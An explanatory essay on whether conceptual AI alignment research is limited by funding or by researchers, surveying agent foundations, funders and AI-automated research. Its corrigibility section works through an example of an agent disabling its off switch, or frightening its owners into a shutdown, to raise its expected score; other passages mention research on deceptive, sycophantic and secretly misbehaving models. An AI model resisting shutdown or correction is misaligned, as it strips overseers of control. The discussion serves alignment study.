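# Is conceptual AI alignment research limited by money or by researchers?

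## What is conceptual alignment research, and who pays for it?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations they didn't foresee when they built it. Alignment researchers look for ways to build such systems, and for ways to check whether a system is aligned, while people can still correct their mistakes.

Most AI alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models. Conceptual alignment research is a much smaller body of work on what alignment requires, done mainly through definitions, arguments and proofs. Its best-known part, agent foundations, is the search for mathematical theories of agents, their goals and their reasoning. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a chess program or, arguably, a firm.

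Arb Research, a consultancy that catalogues the field each year, described the hoped-for route in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Researchers would first learn to describe agents rigorously, in terms that do not depend on what the agents are made of. They would then prove which kinds of aligned agent are impossible and what conditions the possible ones must meet. Finally, they would use the theory to design a system that stays safe while it examines and rewrites itself. The field is still on the early steps.

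### An agent that accepts correction

People will make mistakes when they build a powerful AI system, and they will want to switch it off or change its goal. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets them. But *Orthodox Problems* (2025), by the same team, argues that an agent optimising for a goal has instrumental reasons to resist, because it can achieve almost any goal better if it is still running.

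Suppose, for example, that an agent scores 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if its owners switch it off, which they will do with probability 0.3. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch and loses 1 point for doing so, its expected score is 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no malice.

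The natural fix is to give points for shutdown as well. If shutdown earns 12 points, the agent has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by frightening its owners. If shutdown earns exactly 10, the agent is indifferent because it scores 10 either way. It won't give up a point to disable the switch, but it also won't give up a point to repair a broken switch or to install one in the next system it builds. Researchers want a definition of preferences under which an agent leaves the switch alone, keeps it in working order and still does useful work.

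The *Shallow review* lists several attempts from 2025. Elliott Thornley proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Max Harms had earlier proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal, and in 2025 he published *Serious Flaws in CAST*, a critique of his own scheme.

### An agent inside its own world

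The usual mathematics of decision-making treats an agent as separate from the world it acts on, like a chess player looking at a board. The player can keep the whole board in mind, and nothing on it can change how the player thinks. But a real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world the system has to reason about. A complete model of that world would have to include a model of the system, which would include the system's own model of the world, and so on. Other agents can copy or predict the system, and it may be able to rewrite itself.

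A standard puzzle shows how ordinary reasoning can fail here. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it chooses by proving statements about what follows from each choice. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that finds a proof of this statement will take the $5 because of it, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that such a proof exists for some agents of this design. Each step is valid, but the agent absurdly takes the smaller amount. Researchers lack a theory of what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent whose code already determines what it will do.

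Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described problems of this sort in *Embedded Agency* in 2018. The problems are still largely open, and in the 2026 announcement *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen still refers readers to that essay for the motivation behind most of the new team's projects. One project is about how minds form concepts, another is about when an agent should trust another agent or a later version of itself, and a third is about finding better foundations for game theory.

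### Why the results are hard to judge early

Experimental alignment research, by comparison, can produce measurements that another laboratory can check. In work on emergent misalignment, for example, researchers train a language model further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, then measure how often it misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on this question alone in its 2025 edition and calls the agenda new. Work on monitoring a model's written reasoning can be checked in a similar way, since researchers can plant misconduct and count how often the monitor misses it.

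Theorists reply that such results are about current models. Gillen argues that most engineering fields can reason precisely about situations nobody has seen yet, but that the field of AI cannot. He has in mind systems far more capable than people, after they have learned for a long time, modified themselves and interacted with other agents. Researchers can only extrapolate to those situations from experiments on current models.

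Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, approaches the question of how to tell good theory from bad by starting with the usual views of science and mathematics. A scientific theory explains something observed and makes predictions that can fail, while a mathematical theorem has to follow from its axioms, which need not describe anything real. Agent foundations falls between the two, because its theorems are supposed to hold for real machines, but those machines do not exist yet. A referee can check a proof about corrigible agents without knowing whether its definition of "agent" fits anything a company will build.

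The researchers also don't share a method. In a dialogue about the history of chaos theory, Altair and Elizabeth consider the view that a paradigm is just a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. People in agent foundations often call their field pre-paradigmatic, which on this view means they have no agreed set of methods. A reader concluded in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* that the discussion under Altair's essay did not settle even what kind of inquiry agent foundations is. There are few if any benchmarks, and much of the work is published as forum posts.

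People in the field disagree about how much this matters. Some of them debated it in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) by Ryan Kidd, who had just given money to PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Nora Ammann, who co-founded the programme, wrote that she had seen many compelling lines of theory come to nothing because no feedback from real systems guided them. Adam Scholl doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as resting on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, the programme's research director, answered that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not gained from the industrial advances around them. Scholl and Teixeira both accept that theory has to be tested against evidence at some point, but they disagree about how soon and in how recognisable a form. That is most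 of what a funder has to judge when deciding on a two-page proposal by a deadline. Another participant, who led the programme's fellowship that year, added that basic research of this kind has no publication venue of its own, so funders cannot rely on a journal's assessment either.

### How many people do it

Probably a few dozen people work full-time on conceptual alignment research. The closest category in the *Shallow review* is "Theory", which contains nine research agendas. The review estimates full-time staff for eight of them, mostly at "1-10" each, for a total of between 14 and 73 people. It gives no estimate for the ninth, agent foundations proper.

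Both ends of that range are doubtful. The sum may count some people twice, since John Wentworth and David Lorell each appear under two of the eight agendas that have figures. It also leaves out anyone who works only on agent foundations proper. As a check, the nine entries name about 40 different people, although the lists are incomplete and some of those people have other jobs. Counting by employer gives a much lower number. CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal, three groups that specialise in agent foundations, had about eight staff in total in 2025, but that leaves out everyone who works alone or inside a larger institution.

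The estimates are also guesses by outsiders. Arb's staff spent about two hours on each entry, by their own account in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, and a commenter there found invented titles in the entry on his own organisation's work. They used only public information, and they concede in their *Methodology* that they mostly catch "legible work on legible problems", so their approach is poorly suited to this field. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), put Altair's group at "1-10" people, and Altair replied in the comments that he would call it 2.

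Organisations that work openly on technical AI safety employed roughly 600 people full time in 2025, though that figure misses a good deal of academic work. Even the top of the range for conceptual researchers, 73, is about an eighth of that. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

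The newest team, Resolution, works on automating alignment research. It adds little to the total because three of the five founding members Gillen names already appear in the 2025 lists. The founders continue a tradition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024 (MIRI 2024). Resolution plans to hire more experienced researchers soon, and juniors later.

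### Who pays

Six funders matter most for what follows. Some of the judgements below are the opinions of one well-placed volunteer, plex, who has helped projects raise about $2 million and has friends among the grantees. They come from plex's commentary *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*.

- Coefficient Giving, which was Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives away mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has far more money than the other private funders here. It also paid for the *Shallow review*.
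- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and has long specialised in grants to individuals. plex suspected that it had little left to give.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money, chiefly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on the advice of a panel of recommenders. Its process suits organisations better than individuals.
- Manifund is a website where applicants post proposals in public. It hands budgets to regranters, people who each decide alone what to fund.
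- The Alignment Project is a grant programme of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. plex urged it to add agent foundations to its research priorities.
- ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, backs work on AI systems whose outputs provably meet a formal specification.

The funders overlap in what they support. According to the *Shallow review*, SFF, ARIA, the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving all fund Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of both humans and the AI systems we would want. About three people work on the agenda.

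### From application to decision

A theorist who asks SFF for $100,000 fills in a long form that SFF designed for organisations. She can also ask for a speculation grant, which other people with small budgets may approve before the main round. These people have an incentive to guess what the recommenders will favour, but they don't know who the recommenders will be.

Once the round opens, recommenders mark how interested they are in investigating each proposal and declare any conflicts of interest. The others vote on whether a conflict is serious enough for recusal. Someone who works on the software explained in a reply to plex that recommenders then spend most of the round drawing curves. Each recommender draws a curve for every proposal, showing how much good the next dollar would do given the dollars already allotted. The software lets the curve stay flat or fall, but not rise. The recommenders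 use a chart of their sharpest disagreements to decide what to discuss when they meet.

The software then funds the highest-rated dollars first. Suppose one recommender has $250,000 to direct (the figures are again invented). He rates the theorist's first $60,000 at 10 units of good per dollar and her remaining $40,000 at 4. He rates a group that tests current models at 7 units per dollar, up to $200,000. The theorist gets her first $60,000 and the testing group gets the next $190,000, which leaves nothing for her other $40,000. With $300,000, he would have funded both in full. What she receives depends on the size of the pot, who else applied, and a rating the recommender gave to research he may have no good way of assessing. A few individuals do get funded; the same person counted about four in the latest round.

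Manifund works differently. Its regranters don't have to read every application, but Kidd read the one from PIBBSS and published his reasons for funding it. He cited the programme's record of turning experienced academics towards AI safety, and noted that large funders had been moving away from agent foundations. He also worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards more mainstream research, and he had not examined how it chose its fellows. He gave $25,000, the minimum the project had asked for, so that other donors would have time to consider it. He wrote of the research, "I don't really know how to evaluate such research myself", and deferred to experts, by whom he meant the staff of PIBBSS.

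Funders who report a shortage of researchers believe that very few people can make progress on problems with so little feedback, that those few can already find support, and that a larger budget would mostly fund weaker work. Their critics believe that funders caused the shortage. In their view, years of unsteady support led able newcomers to choose other careers and left few mentors to train the rest, and dependable money would in time bring researchers back.

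## What does it mean for a field to be limited by money or by researchers?

A field is limited by money if funders run out of money before they have funded every applicant who is good enough. It is limited by researchers if funders have money left over after funding all of those applicants. An applicant is good enough if funding them meets the funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant.

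The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Talent vs. funding constraints* compares two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One is short of people, since it has $5 million a year but has been trying to hire for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, which just covers its costs, so it is short of money and can't afford to hire several suitable people who have asked it for work.

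Most cases are less clear, so it helps to compare what another million dollars would add with what another capable researcher would add. Imagine a fund that makes $100,000 grants and has spent its budget while ten applicants above its bar still wait for money. Another million dollars would pay for all ten. Another researcher would add much less, even if she were better than everyone waiting, because the fund could pay for her only by dropping somebody else. Now suppose nobody is waiting and the fund has a million dollars it can't place. A second million would also go unspent, but another researcher above the bar could start at once.

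### The answer depends on the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund's published account of its decisions shows how much depends on where a funder sets its bar. Its staff score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average score passes a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and then 2.5 until July 2023. By August 2023, when the fund explained this to donors, the threshold was 2.9, because the fund had more good applications than before and fewer donations.

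The staff also ranked six months of applications and added up what it would cost to fund everything above each threshold. The total was about $5 million at 2.5 and about $7.5 million at 2.0. Imagine that the fund had exactly $5 million. With a bar of 2.9 it would have money left over and could say that it was short of researchers. With a bar of 2.0 it would be $2.5 million short and could say that it needed donations. The applicants and the budget are the same in both cases. (The fund also supports work on pandemics and other risks, so these totals aren't a measurement of alignment research alone.)

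One example in that document involves a theorist, a computer science PhD graduate who asks for $85,000 to spend a year moving into agent foundations. The staff blended real applications to create this fictional one, to protect the applicants. An earlier grant for the graduate to learn machine learning safety had produced no substantial results, and the fund would pay for this one only if its bar were about 2.0. Judged by that bar, the field lacks the money to fund this researcher, but if the bar is 2.5, rejecting the application isn't a missed opportunity.

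Funders also differ in how they set the bar. The Long-Term Future Fund adjusts its bar every few months to match the money it has, so it rarely builds up a surplus, and it raises the bar when donations fall. By its account, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tries instead to make the best grants over decades. A funder like that can hold money back because it expects better grants later. Its report of leftover money therefore depends partly on its judgement of what else the money could do. Someone with a lower opinion of those alternatives would set a lower bar and see a shortage of money.

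For this reason, the applications just below the bar are more informative than the size of the surplus. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* lists fictionalised versions of grants that the fund narrowly made or refused, and tells donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. This directly answers the question about the next million dollars, at least for that fund at that time.

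### "Talent gaps" and "funding gaps"

The argument about money and people predates the present dispute and began in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many early members chose "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, argued against this emphasis in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He thought many causes had more money than they could use well and needed people to do the work.

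Todd defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to her salary. He suggested asking leaders in a field how much money they would give up for a good recruit.

AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy added about $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to fund safety research but thought there were too few capable people. If Open Philanthropy's estimate was right, the field in 2015 was limited by researchers who could write proposals of that quality. Todd also reported that some funders stayed away because they doubted that anyone could make progress, and more applicants alone would not have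 changed their minds.

Todd's definition can give a different answer from the one based on unfunded applicants, because a field can badly need a few exceptional people while turning away many good ones. 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors how much yearly funding they would give up to gain one outstanding colleague. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, an interview, explains that the best researchers produce far more than others but cost a laboratory about the same. By Todd's definition, then, biomedicine is short of talent. But he accepted that many biomedical researchers can't get posts because there isn't enough money, and if some of them are above the funding bar, biomedicine is limited by money too.

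The term caused enough trouble that 80,000 Hours added a warning to the article in April 2019. Its list of corrections, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, starts with the word "talent", since fields are usually short of specific skills rather than talent in general. In AI, for example, 80,000 Hours wanted strategy and policy researchers who could untangle questions in areas with no agreed methods. The gap exists because few people can do this, so most talented people can't fill it.

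A field can have a real shortage of researchers and still reject most applicants. A typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would turn most people away. Many readers had misread "talent gap" as meaning that jobs would be easy to get. Several organisations in a 2018 survey said that neither money nor people was their main constraint, though some readers had assumed that it must be one or the other. An organisation may instead lack managers, for instance, or a clear idea of what to do next.

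By 2021 people were talking about a "funding overhang". In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd put the money committed to the movement at about $46 billion and its active members at about 7,400. He then gave an example with numbers he called semi-made-up. If donors employ 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, the wage bill is $225 million a year. A fortune of $50 billion could pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely, which leaves $775 million a year with nobody to spend it on.

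About $16.5 billion of the real total belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in late 2022. Without that money, the same calculation still leaves about $445 million a year. Yet in late 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of promising applications it had turned down for lack of funds. The overhang calculation compares a stock of wealth with a wage bill. It doesn't show how much the owners will release in a given year, or whether a theorist can get the part meant for theory. Todd estimated that in early 2020 the owners were releasing about $420 million a year, less than 1% of the total. He thought the shortage had probably worsened most for people who could find good ways to spend large sums, run big projects or evaluate grants.

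### The short run and the long run

Within a few months, a funder can only choose among people who already exist. When the Long-Term Future Fund added up its totals, it likewise assumed that applications would get no better even if donations exceeded its hopes. Extra money can still attract someone from another job, but this may be expensive. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that must raise salaries by 10% to attract one more, and gives everyone the raise out of fairness. If the old salary was $100,000, the wage bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the eleventh person costs $210,000, about twice the old salary. The organisation may have to spend even more if the people it wants care little about pay.

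Over several years, money can also pay for training and mentors, and give students reason to expect that the field will still have jobs when they finish their degrees. The supply response is how many more capable researchers a field gains, and how soon, when more money is offered. Economists have tried to measure it in other sciences.

In 2015 Todd expected the response in AI safety to be slow, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. A few years later 80,000 Hours reported that after large new funders entered its priority areas from 2014, demand for people in certain key positions had jumped and supply could not keep up. But it also noticed that some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between the best of them. It did not say which positions these were, so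 this is weak evidence about theorists, who may take much longer to train. Still, the change suggests that a shortage of people can ease within a few years of new money arriving.

Funders who say they can't find enough good applicants are describing the short run, while critics who say steadier funding would have produced those applicants are making a claim about the long run. Both can be right, and a funder's surplus this year can't settle the disagreement.

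### When is training worth its price?

A funder would need to know how many applicants clear its bar and how much it costs to train more people who do. Suppose a fund has $3 million a year, and twelve applicants clear its bar at $150,000 each. It spends $1.8 million on them and uses the remaining $1.2 million to train 12 others at $100,000 each. If a quarter of the trainees reach the bar after two years, the fund has paid $400,000 for each of three new researchers.

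Whether that is a good price depends on how far above the bar the researchers are. If the bar reflects the best other use of the money, a researcher who only just clears it does work worth as much as her grant, so finding her isn't worth an extra $400,000. Training is worth its cost only if successful trainees end up well above the bar.

Suppose they do, and the fund values each year of a successful trainee's work at $100,000 more than her grant. Suppose also that it expects the research to be useful for only seven more years, because very capable AI systems will have arrived by then. A trainee who is ready after two years has five useful years left, which the fund values at $500,000 more than her grants. Subtracting the $400,000 cost of training leaves a net gain of $100,000. The table gives the result for other success rates and delays, with the cost per trainee unchanged.

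| Trainees who reach the bar | Training cost per new researcher | Net gain if ready after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $200,000 | +$300,000 | +$200,000 | +$100,000 |
| 1 in 4 | $400,000 | +$100,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |
| 1 in 6 | $600,000 | −$100,000 | −$200,000 | −$300,000 |

With a two-year delay, training is worth its price only if at least one trainee in five succeeds. With a success rate of one in four, it is worth its price only if the delay is no longer than three years. These limits are close to the starting assumptions, so small, reasonable disagreements about the inputs could lead to opposite conclusions about the programme.

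The success rate should also exclude people who would have reached the bar without the fund's help. If one of the three would have done so, the programme has added only two researchers, at $600,000 each, and it loses money.

Successful training would also end the surplus. Suppose the fund gets $3 million every year, keeps spending whatever is left on training, and loses no researchers. It would support 15 people after two years, 18 after three and nearly 20 after four, when their grants would take up almost the whole budget. The field would then be limited by money instead of researchers, and a fund that hadn't planned for this would have trained people it couldn't support.

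### Can money buy research labour directly?

Until now, people have done the research, but a fund can now also pay for AI systems to do it. If AI systems could do all of it well, a field could hardly be limited by researchers, because spare money would always buy more research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 got different results because they tested AI agents on different tasks.

A team mostly from the AI company Anthropic tested AI agents on problems with a clear score (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method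 and spent about half an hour training a small model with it. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while each agent's model time cost about $4 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding graphics processors, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200.

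The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods and kept the best, while the people could not test and improve their ideas. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. Money already seems able to buy a good deal of research on problems of this kind.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used questions without a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, taking them from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. An agent, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to graphics processors for each question.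 The original researchers then graded its paper on each question as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

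Both agents also finished with more than half of their credit unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. More credit would probably not have helped, just as more money does not help a field limited by researchers. The test covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults. The result may not hold for long, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

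Neither study tested conceptual alignment research. Chen's agents depended on benchmarks, which the field mostly lacks, and the team warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The other study's questions were open-ended, but answering them required experiments. It is still the more relevant of the two, because its agents failed at choosing which ideas were worth testing properly and recognising when to start again. Theorists must make similar choices about definitions, with even less feedback.

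Some parts of the work should be easier to automate than others. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Proving a mathematical result is crisp. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a far more capable one. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is likewise more optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods. He hopes that having AI systems do a great deal of this work would help people automate the rest safely.

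Agent foundations research needs both proofs and good definitions. An AI system might prove a theorem about corrigible agents, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem's definitions fit real machines. Money spent on AI systems may therefore produce proofs well before it produces good definitions.

Even the prospect of this labour affects what a funder should do now. If the fund in the training example expected AI systems to take over the research in four years instead of seven, a trainee who was ready after two years would bring a gain of only $200,000, so half of the trainees would have to succeed for the fund to break even.

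Cheap AI labour might also make good judges of research scarcer. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, late in the automation of alignment research, people would act somewhat like a funding body evaluating the results of its grants. They also expect the remaining errors to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. A fund that bought a thousand machine-written theories of agency would need people who could tell which, if any, were good.

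## What do funders say they would pay for?

Funders who report more money than good applicants are usually talking about AI safety as a whole. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to give AI projects about $1 billion that year from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Yet Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of grantmakers there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that many critical gaps remained for which Coefficient Giving had received no good applications.

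The gaps he listed included a credible scorecard of AI companies, better technology for monitoring models' written reasoning or verifying agreements, and more specialised auditors. None of these is theoretical research. That Coefficient Giving would also pay for more agent foundations research is an inference from his post, and it holds only if the organisation wants such research and has let theorists know.

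Good projects can also lack money while funders have some to spare. A commenter who has sometimes judged grants for SFF named five safety organisations that they thought could put another $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a group doing good work might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other donors. Its extra spending might do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires. Coefficient Giving might have funded it recently and not looked again, or might not have reached it yet. A good theorist could be turned down or kept waiting for the same reasons.

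### From plenty to scarcity and back

For some years before 2023, alignment grantmakers generally said they were short of people to fund. John Wentworth (2023), in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, recalled that they could fund the people and projects they found promising and still have money left over. The donors behind FTX added more money in 2022. According to a commenter on Wentworth's post, they gave out a lot of money and set a low bar for grants, which encouraged more people to join the field. Some of the projects probably didn't deserve the money. Others were good but had failed to get grants before because the applicants lacked connections or wrote poor proposals.

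FTX collapsed in November 2022 and left some promised grants unpaid. Some organisations were afraid to spend grants they had already received, in case they had to return the money. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for funding, and the next grant rounds at other funders drew far more applications than they could support. In July 2023 Wentworth wrote that the old situation had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants could not fund all the applications that met a basic standard of promise, and much the same about the Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for his own work.

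Wentworth was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth, and some commenters thought the shortage had begun months earlier. He argued that grants for recruiting and training newcomers now made much less sense to funders, because they could not fund all the promising applicants they already had.

The shortage probably affected individuals more than organisations. According to another commenter's comparison of AI safety grants in 2022, Open Philanthropy made 53 grants worth over $70 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 worth about $5 million. The average grant was about $1.3 million at Open Philanthropy and $38,000 at the fund. Many agent foundations researchers work alone or in very small groups, so they may have depended mainly on funders like the Long-Term Future Fund, which had less to give. Commenters estimated that between 40% and two-thirds of the fund's money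 came from Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy could have eased the fund's shortage.

Open Philanthropy's own giving then grew quickly, and kept growing after it became Coefficient Giving. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel gave totals for his technical AI safety team. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) has larger totals because it also counts security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them).

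| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $40 million | over $140 million | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across the wider group in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Good Ventures, its main donor, was eager to accelerate its giving and that the AI boom would probably bring new donors.

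The highest estimate of the number of people doing conceptual alignment research is 73. If each cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the whole field would cost $14.6 million, about 1.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The organisation could afford to fund every theorist now working, so if one goes unfunded, it is because the organisation chooses to spend its money on other things or because nobody there has time to consider the application.

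Mendel's account also suggests that the number of good applications is not fixed. The technical team roughly tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and it thinks the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team could spend far more money at the old standard once it had enough staff to look for good grants. This is the team's opinion of its own grants, in a post meant to recruit colleagues, so it deserves some caution.

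One of Mendel's examples shows how a funder can change what people apply for. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger. Several conversations led to a more ambitious proposal, and Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to pursue it. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

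### The open call of 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (February 2025) invited proposals for technical research and offered roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants first sent 300 words, and most grants would be worth between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding. It was a poor test of demand among theorists, because it discouraged many of them from applying in their own subject.

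The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites, left ten unmarked, and said it would set a high bar for the other three, which it advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid. Most of the favourites involved experiments on current models, such as looking for inputs that make a model pursue a forbidden goal, or training a model to misbehave in secret and checking whether standard safety methods catch it. Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, and that it was not a ranking of what mattered most.

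Two of the areas were plainly theoretical. One favourite was estimating how often a model will do something very rare and very bad. If a model causes a disaster on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a case. Researchers would instead estimate the probability from what they know about the model's internal workings. Open Philanthropy recommended this area to people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

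The other area was the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others when many would fit the data. A good theory of these biases might explain why models behave well in new situations, or how likely training is to produce a model that schemes against its developers. In the detailed guide to the call, Open Philanthropy (2025) required that such theories not rely on unrealistic assumptions. Researchers also had to check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their claims. Open Philanthropy preferred experiments to mathematics wherever experiments could answer the question.

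Open Philanthropy placed agent foundations in a different area, "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", which had the high bar. Much of this area was for essays, such as critiques of research agendas, or plans for what to do if very powerful AI arrives soon. Open Philanthropy said it "may also be interested" in foundational research on agency, such as how to identify an agent and which superintelligent minds would stay stable when they reflect on themselves. Applicants needed a strong record of progress in philosophically difficult subjects, and ideally some connection to experiments.

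The guide gave two reasons for the high bar. Research in this area had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". A theorist could also propose an entirely new approach to aligning superintelligence, perhaps starting with a three- or six-month planning grant, but the guide set the same high bar for those proposals and gave a similar warning about expertise.

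For example, a mathematician who finished her doctorate two years ago and has a new definition of corrigibility might reasonably not apply. Her work isn't about trained networks, so it doesn't fit the area on inductive biases. The other two possible areas both call for a strong track record, which she lacks, and the guide advises her to choose another topic if she can. If others like her also didn't apply, the funder would receive few proposals from such researchers, even if there were many of them.

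There is also no public count of the proposals received, or of how many were about theory. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the updated page for the call, doesn't give these numbers, and neither does Mendel's review of the year. The call closed on schedule on 15 April 2025. The form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for applicants whom the organisation had asked to revise their proposals, and new applicants who applied late had to meet a high standard.

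Coefficient Giving did close another call, for AI governance proposals, on 25 January 2026 so that its staff could do more active grantmaking, which means finding people and shaping projects rather than judging the applications that arrive. Its *Request for Proposals* explained that it had meant to keep the call open indefinitely and to fund or recommend every application above its general bar. Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation would rather have had enough staff to keep the call open and do more active grantmaking too.

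Active grantmaking may suit theorists who would never think to apply, as Gross's example suggests. But grantmakers have to decide what research is missing before they look for people to do it. When an open call closes, theorists whose subject the grantmakers don't consider a gap lose the chance to propose it.

### Does the largest funder neglect theory?

Critics think that Coefficient Giving underinvests in theory because few of its grantmakers understand the case for it. One critic made this argument under Mendel's post after three calls with the organisation. The critic thought Coefficient Giving was perfectly capable of funding the work that people with strong technical views of the hard problems would choose. In the critic's view, Mendel and some others understood a fair amount of the reasoning, but most of their colleagues did not.

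According to the same critic, ordinary conversations are unlikely to change this. Most people who explain theory to a grantmaker are also asking for money, which gives the grantmaker a reason to discount what they say. Theorists also tend to be bad at describing experimental research in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers may conclude that the theorists don't understand it.

Some critics connect the charge to Coefficient Giving's broader strategy. They believe it is counting on moderately well-aligned AI systems to do the rest of alignment research, and is paying for the experiments that would make those systems trustworthy enough to help. People would still have to know what to ask for and how to recognise a safe answer, which the critics think requires much more theory than anyone is funding. They also worry that other donors see how much Coefficient Giving spends on technical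 research and assume that it funds enough theory.

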